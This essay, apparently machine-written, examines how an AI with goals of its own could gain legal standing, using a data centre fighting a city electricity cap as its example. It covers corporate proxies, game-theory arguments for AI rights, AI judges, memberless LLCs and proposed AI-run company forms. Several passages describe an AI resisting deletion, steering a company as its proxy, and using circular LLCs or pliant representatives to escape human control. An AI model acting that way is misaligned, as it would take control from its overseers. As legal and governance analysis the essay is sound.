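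Kolt finds something similar in the history of companies, which gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends. He also gives a small example of AI models gaining a role without scheming, because people offered it to them. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, a document that guides their behaviour, names several Claude models among its contributors. The document differs from legislation because it belongs to a private company, which can rewrite it. But the models still helped write rules for themselves, and they didn't need legal status to do so.

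One reply is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that only makes matters worse. He expects movements and countermovements, driven as much by how people interpret AI as by what it does, just as a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. The mere expectation of very advanced AI might cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a social singularity. On a smaller scale, the company's victory over the cap might lead furious residents to elect a council that passes a stricter one.

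Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would resist or how such conflicts would go, but they do explain why resistance might fail. A remedy in one area can create weakness in another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on AI's influence, including restrictions on its ownership of assets, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting round it. Neither side can settle the matter with evidence from societies that have been through it, and Jedlička calls his own historical comparisons mainly heuristic. Very tentatively, people seem more likely to oppose a higher electricity bill than a slow change in whose advice the council takes.

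### Whose victory it is when a firm wins

If the company defeats the cap, the outcome matches the goals of the AI in the data centre, but that alone doesn't mean the AI brought it about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, with no single agent causing a decisive event. By that description, people can lose control without any particular AI having taken it.

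The answer is less clear if the AI played a part. Suppose it wrote the memo that convinced the directors to sue. If they had asked for advice and could have ignored it, the AI was a tool that worked well, and the victory belongs to the company. If the AI wrote the memo to serve its own goal, it influenced the outcome as a principal, though it still needed the directors to agree.

A conflict of interest would show who was in control. If the city offered the company a large tax cut in return for accepting the limit on night-time electricity, the directors would welcome this, but the AI would lose the electricity it was trying to protect. Signing the deal would show that the lawsuit had been the company's all along, whereas if the AI could get the directors to refuse a deal that was plainly good for shareholders, the company would have become its proxy. Until such an offer is made, an outsider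 can't easily tell these cases apart, and a long record of wins that suited both the company and the AI would not settle who was in control.

Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could shift control of a firm from people to AI systems. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to competitors that let AI systems decide about investments and suppliers. Directors might keep signing decisions long after they have lost the ability to judge them. The AI would then have the use of a legal person with standing and money, even though no one had intended to give it one.

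This route works only for goals that suit a firm well enough for it to start pursuing them. Many companies support cheap electricity for data centres, for example. If an AI wanted the city to do something useless to everyone else, no company would already be lobbying for it, and the AI would have to go back to hiring and persuading people.

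## The view that an AI could win recognition in its own name

An AI that became a legal person would need helpers much less. It could hold its own electricity contract, hire its own lawyer and perhaps sue the city itself. People created the legal part of the deficit and could undo it. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who opposes legal personhood for AI, accepts in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that a state could grant it, and expects that other states would then probably recognise it too. An AI might therefore need to persuade only one legislature. Lawmakers might agree because they thought personhood would make people safer, or because an AI's work had become too good to turn down.

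### Rights for the sake of human safety

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the safety argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider an AI that is roughly as capable as people, plans ahead and wants things its owner does not. Current law would treat such a system as property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by only 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI cannot pursue its goals once the owner deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. Because the police and courts would back the owner, it also has a reason to treat people in general as opponents.

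Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, AIs and humans. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, but that order depends on assumptions,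 such as that attacking is better than having to defend.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might not help either. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it well enough that it preferred obeying to rebelling. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, which leaves the humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so the arrangement would fail. The AI would also doubt the promise, since everything it gained would be a loss to humans.

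The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small contract that benefits both, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each deal earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while the two sides can go on trading, and after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than from an attack. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who damaged it, since otherwise their offers could amount to threats. Companies already have these rights.

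Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these cases had broadly similar abilities and needs, and an AI and its trading partners might not.

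### Where the bargain could break down

The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, it would generally just take more deals for peace to be worth more than attack. That is true only if each deal is discounted by less than about 0.06% relative to the one before. At 0.1%, even an endless series of deals adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the payoff from a successful attack. A slight risk at each step that trade will collapse has much the same effect. Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of agreements, but the deals would have to be quick or valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

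Even when peace is better for both sides, conflict is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still choose to dominate the AI, so that the sacrifice signals that people mean to cooperate.

The AI also has to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would lose her $500 in billings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines, even if it could do the job better itself. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy might do better to take it from them than to trade. This is a problem for the theory in the ordinance example, where the AI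 is short of electricity.

Another worry is that an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest legal duties to prevent this, including bans on an AI improving itself without human oversight and on its investing in weapons or political influence. They add that rights could make a war worse by delaying it, but could not make one more likely, because in their model such an AI attacks anyway if it has no rights. That conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose, and readers have little reason to accept it if they think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

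### Personhood without a vote

These rights would not give the AI a vote on the ordinance or in council elections. They might give it standing to challenge the ordinance if a court accepted that the cap had cost it money. However, the proposal concerns contracts, property and damages rather than challenges to legislation. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights. They note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property in countries where they cannot vote.

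Similar proposals on internet forums would give AI systems market rights and liability but leave votes for later. One difficulty with votes is that an AI able to copy itself could cast many ballots. At least one proposal would let AI systems lobby because companies may. It plays down the danger by arguing that companies have had little success in turning wealth into political power, though the tobacco industry's record suggests otherwise. Whether AI systems may lobby matters here because an AI that could openly fund a campaign against the ordinance might never need to sue.

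*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a more cautious scheme and separates the legal question from whether AI systems are conscious or deserve moral concern. An AI would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The operating company could own things, make contracts and appear in court. The humans would bear ultimate liability and could reverse the arrangement. Brensing sees this as a precaution against a time when developers and owners are responsible for an AI's decisions only on paper. But the AI would keep its place only as long as the holding company allowed, so it would be recognized mainly for pursuing goals that people tolerated.

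Chesterman divides the arguments for AI personhood into instrumental ones, based on its usefulness, and inherent ones, based on what the AI deserves. He finds neither kind sufficient yet. The usual instrumental argument is that someone must be liable when an autonomous system does harm. But while a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to the people in it, an AI person might let its makers "hide behind synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing. Commerce does not require the change either, since the law already upholds contracts that software makes on someone's behalf.

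Those who argue that AI systems deserve legal personhood in their own right often compare them to the slaves, women and indigenous peoples whom the law once denied full personhood. Chesterman thinks this comparison overlooks the difference between feeling something and simulating it. He dismisses Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017 as a publicity stunt. In his view, no state has to make AI systems legal persons, and all should refrain for now, though he allows that superintelligence might force lawyers to reconsider.

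His point about liability is strongest for AI as a tool or delegate, where there is a manufacturer or user to hold responsible. It has less force against Salib and Goldstein, who worry about an AI that its owner cannot reliably control, and who would let it own property that a victim could claim. Still, a manufacturer could set up an AI person with hardly any money for victims to claim. Brensing cites a similar warning by the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and undermine democratic control. Lawmakers could require such companies to hold funds or insurance, but they would then have to check who really made the decisions.

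### Recognition earned by results

The other argument starts from the quality of an AI's work. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes that we judge a machine by its output and ignore its process. He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. In a test of an AI that writes legal briefs, ten lawyers would write ten briefs each, and the AI would write briefs on the same issues. Ten retired judges, without knowing who wrote what, would then say which briefs persuaded them most. The AI passes if it does at least as well as the average lawyer, since that is who it would replace.

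An AI that passed Volokh's test could next draft opinions for a judge to edit, and later recommend how to decide the case. If judges regularly adopted its drafts, Volokh would let it decide cases itself. It would write an opinion for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. He would use a different test for questions of fact. He worries about people hacking the system, and thinks the change would probably require amending federal and state constitutions. In a lecture reported by Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it becomes hard to explain "why we should prefer judges who are proven to produce a worse work product".

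Volokh called the article "unusually speculative" when he announced it in *Chief Justice Robots*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. But each step in his plan requires people to accept only a little more than the last. Businesses tired of legal fees would pay to develop the AI brief-writer, and adapting it for the courts should then be cheap. By the time anyone proposed an AI judge, lawyers might have relied on AI drafts for years. This is a plausible way for an AI to gain what Suchman called cognitive legitimacy.

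Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who interpret laws by their wording, have to welcome AI judges. He imagines a country founded in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called "Judge.AI" applies them and can give people advisory opinions before they act. The proposal is much easier to accept in a new country, because nobody there has to give up judges they already trust.

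Volokh's test has a similar gap, because the panel doesn't know which opinions the AI wrote, but the people in court would. A blind test can show that an AI's opinions are good, but not whether someone who lost a case would accept the ruling. It could also miss bias across many cases. Suppose an AI judge can write a convincing opinion for either side of any close case, and always decides close cases in favour of data centres. Every opinion might pass the test, and people would notice the pattern only by comparing many rulings. Human judges can be biased in the same way, but one human judge hears far fewer cases than a system used in every court.

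In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects the idea of AI judges altogether. Even if an AI accurately predicted how a good human judge would rule, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh would presumably reply that what matters is whether the opinion is sound. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection is stronger against AI judges than against AI litigants, which only make arguments for someone else to judge.

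Becoming a judge would be an odd way for an AI to pursue its own goal. A judge who owned a data centre would have to step aside from a case about the ordinance, and an AI that depended on one should do the same. Volokh's AI judge would have authority as a delegate of the state. If people learned that it was also pursuing its own goals, they would have good reason to remove it.

### Whether people can consent to what they cannot assess

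An AI can win recognition by its results only if people can tell whether those results are good. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls required governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens can follow. Joseph Raz let people defer to an authority whose reasoning they don't understand, provided they can assess its record. Philip Pettit holds that free citizens must be able to contest power, which requires them to recognize when someone is using it arbitrarily. If an AI's abilities were far enough beyond ours, people might be unable to do any of this.

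Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might keep the AI within its limits and make the arrangement hold up under stress, but giving citizens reasons they can understand and keeping them free from domination would need new political theory. Checks that work independently on a body such as a central bank would also start to fail together when applied to the AI, because they all depend on the same human ability to oversee it. Rost also cites David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best has a right to rule, which is a problem for anyone who would extend Volokh's test from judges to governments.

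Consent doesn't always require understanding. Patients agree to operations they could not explain, but they can ask about the surgeon's record or get a second opinion. How well people could check an AI depends on what they are agreeing to. They could have an AI's vaccine tested before paying for it. They could read an AI judge's opinions, though they might miss a pattern across thousands of cases. With an AI government, they might never know what a different policy would have achieved. Consent therefore looks most meaningful for the small deals that Salib and Goldstein propose, although many sensible deals could add up to a transfer of wealth that nobody had agreed to.

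Rost asks whether people would be right to accept an AI's authority, but legitimacy contests depend on whether they do accept it. If a country changed its law and voters chose an AI as mayor for reasons they couldn't assess, philosophers might deny that the voters' consent counted, but the AI would still be mayor. The argument is a good reason to refuse an AI such power, but it doesn't show that people would refuse.

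### Whether recognition would reduce covert action

Open recognition could make covert action less attractive. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it, with larger fines for worse offences. Regulators could make it disclose what it does, as they do with public companies. It would also have less need for human allies like those in Karnofsky's scenario to hold property for it.

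Companies give some reason to doubt this view. They can own property and go to court, but some pay for front organisations because the public distrusts them. An AI with legal personhood could have the same motive to use front organisations, and its earnings would give it more to spend on them.

The ban that Salib and Goldstein suggest on buying political influence could even strengthen an AI's motive for secrecy, because the AI could earn money legally but would have to hide any that it spent on politics. Letting it lobby openly would remove some of the need for secrecy but would also let its wealth into politics. No country has tried either policy with an AI that has goals of its own. Recognition would probably reduce secret ownership more than secret campaigning, because an AI that could own a data centre openly might still prefer to have the neighbours oppose the cap on its behalf.

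## Whether an AI can get into court

An AI that wanted a judge to strike down the ordinance would face stricter rules than it would at a council meeting, where a clerk may file a comment from anyone. The judge must first be satisfied that the plaintiff has a right to bring the case. The AI could ask to sue in its own name, or it could act through a company, which the law already accepts as a person. In the United States, an AI cannot currently sue in its own name. It can act through a company to some extent, although lawyers disagree about how far.

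### What a plaintiff has to show

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said this means a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of her own. The defendant's conduct must be the cause of the injury, and a ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy it. She also needs a law that allows people in her position to sue. State courts have their own rules, which are sometimes looser, but they also require a plaintiff the law recognises as a party.

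The AI in the data centre would have little trouble showing cause and remedy, because the cap creates the electricity shortage and striking down the cap would end it. Injury would be harder to show, because a court would probably count only the owner's loss.

### Whales, a monkey and an elephant

The closest precedents are about animals. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over US Navy sonar that he said was injuring them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found nothing in Article III of the Constitution that limits lawsuits to human plaintiffs. It reasoned that Congress could authorise suits in an animal's name, just as the law allows suits in the names of companies, ships and small children. But the suit failed because none of the environmental statutes in the case authorised animals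 to sue.

*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) concerned a macaque that took pictures of itself with a photographer's camera. The animal rights group PETA sued the photographer for infringing the monkey's copyright, acting as the monkey's "next friend", a person who sues on behalf of someone unable to do so, such as a child. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the monkey met the constitutional test for standing, but only because it was bound by an earlier decision about whales, which the majority thought was wrong. The monkey lost because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue. The court also held that an animal cannot have a next friend unless Congress provides for it.

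The Nonhuman Rights Project sought to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled against the group by five votes to two, holding that the procedure protects the liberty of human beings.

An AI would be a stronger candidate than an elephant in some respects, because it could instruct a lawyer, keep a contract and, if the law let it own money, pay damages. But the lawyers for the whales and for Happy the elephant could point to suffering that most people believe in, whereas many people doubt that an AI can be hurt at all. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an AI could sue in federal court under its own name only if Congress allowed it. Getting that permission would take political support, and an AI cannot vote.

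### Inventors and authors

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought two well-known court cases about AI, but neither decided whether an AI can sue. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patents held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be human, so Thaler could not name his AI system DABUS as the inventor on a patent application.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* was about a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Thaler applied to register its copyright in 2018, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the only author and himself as the owner (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Copyright Office refused because the work had no human author. A district judge and an appeals court upheld the refusal, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to review it. The Supreme Court does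 not rule on who was right when it declines to hear a case, though Bomboy describes this as the justices agreeing with the lower court.

The decision was also narrow, because the appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act and did not reach the constitutional arguments. It added that a person can still be the author of a work they make using an AI. Thaler himself was the plaintiff in both cases, so the courts had a human party. Still, the rulings suggest that judges will read words like "inventor" and "author" as referring to people unless a legislature tells them otherwise, and they might well read "plaintiff" the same way.

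### States that rule out AI personhood

Some state legislatures have already told courts not to treat AI systems as legal persons. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counts at least nine states that have passed or considered laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. Some of these measures were aimed mainly at other things. Utah's law lists 11 kinds of thing that cannot be persons, and legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the list into their own bills. Washington's bill, which covers the weather and astronomical objects as well as AI, appeared three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river.

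Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026), a page on an unofficial tracker, last shows the bill waiting for a floor vote on 21 April. It appears to have stalled there, as most of the state's AI bills did that session, according to Eger's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Bills in Tennessee and Ohio were still pending in June 2026.

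The sponsors mostly share Chesterman's worry about companies escaping blame. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, said in an interview that an AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies should not be able to blame it for accidents (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). He also had lawsuits by AI systems in mind, and said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that the bill would prevent people from using AI "to claim legal standing".

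A later legislature can repeal these laws like any ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review overstates their legal force when it objects that they close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no provision for reviewing the science. A state also cannot stop Congress from letting AI systems sue under federal law. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law for interfering with the powers of the courts, and the case is pending. But a ban makes recognition harder to get, because a single sympathetic judge would not be enough and supporters of AI personhood would have to persuade legislators to reverse themselves.

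Most of the bans do little about companies. Oklahoma's bill would not have changed the status of existing companies, according to BillTrack50, another legislative tracker. By contrast, Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* reports that Ohio's bill would forbid AI systems to own property or hold a decision-making role in a company, and would make users or developers responsible for any harm an AI causes. The trade group TechNet, whose members include several leading AI firms, complained that the bill's definition of AI could cover almost any software that follows rules, and the sponsor promised to tighten it. A legislature that wanted to keep AI systems out of court would need something like Ohio's ban on AI decision-makers in companies, since a company can sue no matter who or what makes its decisions.

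### The Moltbook lawsuit

In early 2026, news sites reported that an AI had sued a human. The AI was an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened that January. According to *Moltbook*, an article on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, the agent filed its case in Orange County, North Carolina, on 1 February through a human representative. Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa* ("An AI takes a human to court") said the agent sought $100 for unpaid work and bad treatment on a shared project, and described the representative as a next friend. The Ninth Circuit had refused to let PETA act as next friend for the macaque, but its rulings do not bind courts in North Carolina.

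No ruling in the case is known, and nothing suggests that a judge accepted the agent as a plaintiff. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* called the case a stunt because an agent has no legal personhood and is not a company. A $100 dispute would normally go to small claims court. The form for such claims, the North Carolina Administrative Office of the Courts' *Complaint for Money Owed* (2024), has two boxes to describe the plaintiff, "Individual" and "Corporation".

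People also bet on the case. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* shows a market with $663,000 in trades on whether someone would file a suit naming a Moltbook agent as plaintiff. A suit would count even if the court then dismissed it for lack of standing. In the last trades, a bet that would pay a dollar if the filing happened cost 99.9 cents, so traders were evidently almost certain that someone had filed. But that price isn't a court record, and anyone who had bet on "Yes" stood to gain by filing, so the episode is poor evidence that an AI wanted anything from a court.

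### Suing through a person, and being sued

A dispute between a South Carolina businessman and Meta is a better guide to what AI agents can do in a lawsuit today. Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops, had given an AI agent called Baby Mia access to his Facebook accounts. Meta's systems misidentified the agent as a hacker and suspended his business pages for about a week. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reports that Baby Mia then wrote to members of Congress, complained to federal regulators, approached several lawyers and journalists, and helped prepare a lawsuit. Thomas said the agent had sent more than 100 messages and that he had written few of them, if any.

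Baby Mia did not need standing, because Thomas was the plaintiff and the lost business was his. The agent acted as his delegate, but an AI with a goal of its own would have needed a plaintiff whose injury happened to fit that goal. Thomas got his pages back before any court had ruled, after a senator's office took up his complaint, so the agent's letters may have helped him more than the lawsuit did.

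When an AI is accused of doing harm, courts again look for a person or company to hold responsible. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on a new section of California's civil code, in force since January, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the section works as intended, it gives companies a strong reason to keep control of their agents, including any that might try to use the company's own right to sue.

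### A company with no members

A company doesn't have to convince a judge that it is a person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for more than a decade that American law already allows software to run a company with no human in charge. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are known as members. A private document called an operating agreement sets out how an LLC makes decisions. Bayern, in *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021), and earlier articles, describes a way to hand those decisions to a program:

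1. A person creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. Contracts often depend on outside events, as when a house sale depends on an inspection. Bayern sees no reason why the event can't be a program's output, as long as someone can prove in court what the output was.
3. The person gives the company whatever the program needs, such as money, computers and the rights to the software.
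4. The person resigns, which leaves a company with no members and an agreement that nobody has the power to change.

The company could then own property, make contracts and "cause lawsuits to be filed". The method would work for almost anything whose decisions a court could verify. Bayern points out that a dog could control an LLC if the agreement listed conditions the dog could trigger.

Step 4 is the controversial one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for the states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern considers this a default rule that the operating agreement can replace, and he cites the act's official comment in support. The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. The 90 days do look more like time for a family to deal with a dead relative's business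 than permission to do without owners. A judge who cared about the law's purpose might well side with Scherer, though the text and official comment could lead a judge to side with Bayern.

Even if Bayern is wrong about this, his *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) offers a workaround. The founder creates two LLCs with identical agreements that put the software in charge, makes each company a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each LLC now has exactly one member, so the 90-day period never begins. The founder could instead keep human members but write an agreement so hard to amend that they could never take back control. The founder could also pick the most permissive state, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. A company doing business in another state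 normally has to register there before it can sue in that state's courts, but registration would not change who controls it.

Dissolution is a more serious threat. Bayern accepts that courts and state officials could still dissolve such a company, and he doesn't count their oversight when he describes software as making all the internal decisions. Officials can dissolve an LLC that doesn't pay its fees, for example. But under the uniform act, a court normally dissolves an LLC for acting unlawfully only when a member asks it to. A company without members has nobody to make that request, and if two LLCs own each other, each one's only member is a company run by the same software. Legislators could solve much of this by making the 90-day rule mandatory and banning circular ownership.

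If Bayern is right, this would be a considerable advantage for an AI acting as a principal. A human plaintiff can drop a case whenever she likes, but the founder of a memberless LLC would have no say after resigning. The AI would need a person's cooperation only long enough to complete some forms, not for years, and that person might not even know the AI's goal. However, Bayern worries about rigid agreements that no longer fit their circumstances, and an AI makes this problem worse because developers keep updating it. If the agreement named a particular program and someone retrained it, a court might have to decide whether the new version was still in charge.

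### Lawyers and injuries

An AI that owned a company could sue through it, but the company might not have standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing for itself by spending money to oppose a policy it dislikes. An LLC that existed only to fight the ordinance would therefore lack standing in federal court. An LLC that owned servers in the city would have a much stronger claim to standing, because the cap would cost it money.

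The company would also need a lawyer. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a council of prison inmates wanted to sue without paying court fees, and the Supreme Court held that only human beings could have the fees waived. The Court relied on a rule nearly two centuries old that a corporation, unlike an individual, may appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer.

State courts generally follow the same rule, with exceptions for minor cases. In North Carolina, according to teaching material from the UNC School of Government, an LLC may send an agent to small claims court, often an employee who knows the facts. That exception probably wouldn't let an AI speak for its company. According to an authoritative 2006 summary of American agency law, which Bayern quotes, a computer program cannot be an agent and is only an instrument of whoever uses it.

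A lawyer who signs a complaint in federal court certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries and isn't suing merely to harass someone, and a judge can punish her if that's untrue. She would want to know who her client was and who had the authority to instruct her. If the client were a memberless LLC run by an AI, her instructions would come from a program, and some lawyers would refuse the work. But the AI would need only one lawyer to agree, and lawyers routinely represent companies whose owners they have never met.

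### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

A Delaware state committee has proposed a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which an AI agent would manage day-to-day affairs. This would explicitly create something close to what Bayern finds implicit in existing law. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) explains that an AIC could own property, take on debts and sue in its own name, all at the agent's direction. An AI could then decide to go to court, with the AIC as the legally recognised party.

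The proposal still gives people a role, however. Each AIC would have a single member, either a person or an organisation, who must keep enough money in the company to meet its obligations. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to fund it properly or using it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. A committee would decide which AICs to admit to a supervised trial. Its members would include Delaware's secretary of state, its attorney general and the chief justice of its supreme court, so the chief justice would help choose which AI-run companies could later appear in the state's courts.

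An AIC would also have to keep a log of its activities and tell anyone it dealt with that it was a test entity without the state's endorsement. Officials could suspend it, withdraw its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would end after 30 months.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that people will put AI agents in charge of businesses anyway, so it is better to have a visible entity with money that the law can hold liable. Both have a stake in the plan, Nay as head of Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind it, and Patibanda-Sanchez as secretary of state. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, wonders why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a system from liability, and mentions that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would protect them. He also relays a report that legislators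 probably won't see the bill until 2027, so nobody can form an AIC yet.

An AIC that ran the data centre could probably challenge the cap, but this route would be awkward for an AI with a secret goal. Opponents could demand the log in court, and the committee could shut the company down if it disliked what it found. A member who saw the lawsuit draining the company's funds would also have good reason to complain. The scheme suits an AI acting as a delegate much better than one acting as a principal.

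### Argentina's non-human corporation

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a more ambitious bill, which would replace the general company law of 1972 and create a category called the non-human corporation. AI agents or robots could run such a company, sign contracts and hold assets, and it would not need human shareholders. President Javier Milei hopes the change, along with low taxes and light regulation, will attract technology firms.

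The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) found that the bill depends on people more than Milei's pitch suggests. Even the most autonomous form of company, which keeps its records on a blockchain, would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation, and the company would need a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. Legal commentators expect a director who configures or supervises the AI to remain answerable for what it does.

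The bill was still before Congress in July 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that it would remove the accountable person that company law exists to provide. Milei replies, much like the Delaware proposal's supporters, that regulators can deal more easily with a named company than with anonymous software. Harari's objection is weaker while a promoter has unlimited liability, but The Next Web reports that critics doubt how well this would protect people once the company was making decisions nobody fully understood. Unlimited liability would also be little help to someone the company had harmed if the promoter had no money.

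The legal representative matters most for access to court. If starting a lawsuit requires the representative's signature, they could refuse to sign. An AI might avoid this by choosing someone who will sign anything, and if the company has no shareholders, nobody else would have an obvious interest in who held the job.

### Speech that the law protects for its audience

An AI might get some help from the courts without being a party to a case. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people who want to hear speech as well as those who speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had any rights.

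Character Technologies, a chatbot company, made a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the company to rely on its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech, and she let most of the case go ahead. The idea that AI-written words deserve protection for their readers' sake is therefore plausible but unsettled.

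If the city banned AI-written articles about the ordinance, a resident who wanted to read them might be able to sue. She would have to show a real connection to the speaker, since the Supreme Court held in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that a general interest in hearing other people's speech is not enough. A regular reader of the AI's articles would have a better claim than someone who had only heard of them. Her right to read them would bind only the government, not website owners. If she won, the AI could keep arguing against the cap, but the cap would remain in force.

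### The people who remain

Each of these routes leaves somebody in a position to help or obstruct the AI:

| Route | Party in court | People the AI would need | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suing in its own name | The AI, if a law allowed it | Legislators willing to change the law | Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny AI personhood |
| Suing through a person | The person | A plaintiff with an injury of their own | Possible now |
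| LLC without members | The company | A founder, who then leaves, and usually a lawyer | Legally disputed |
| Delaware's AIC | The company | A member, an admissions committee and usually a lawyer | Bill expected in 2027 |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | The company | A legal representative and a liable promoter | Before Congress in July 2026 |
| Free-speech claim for an audience | A reader or publisher | Someone the government prevents from reading or publishing | Unsettled for AI output |

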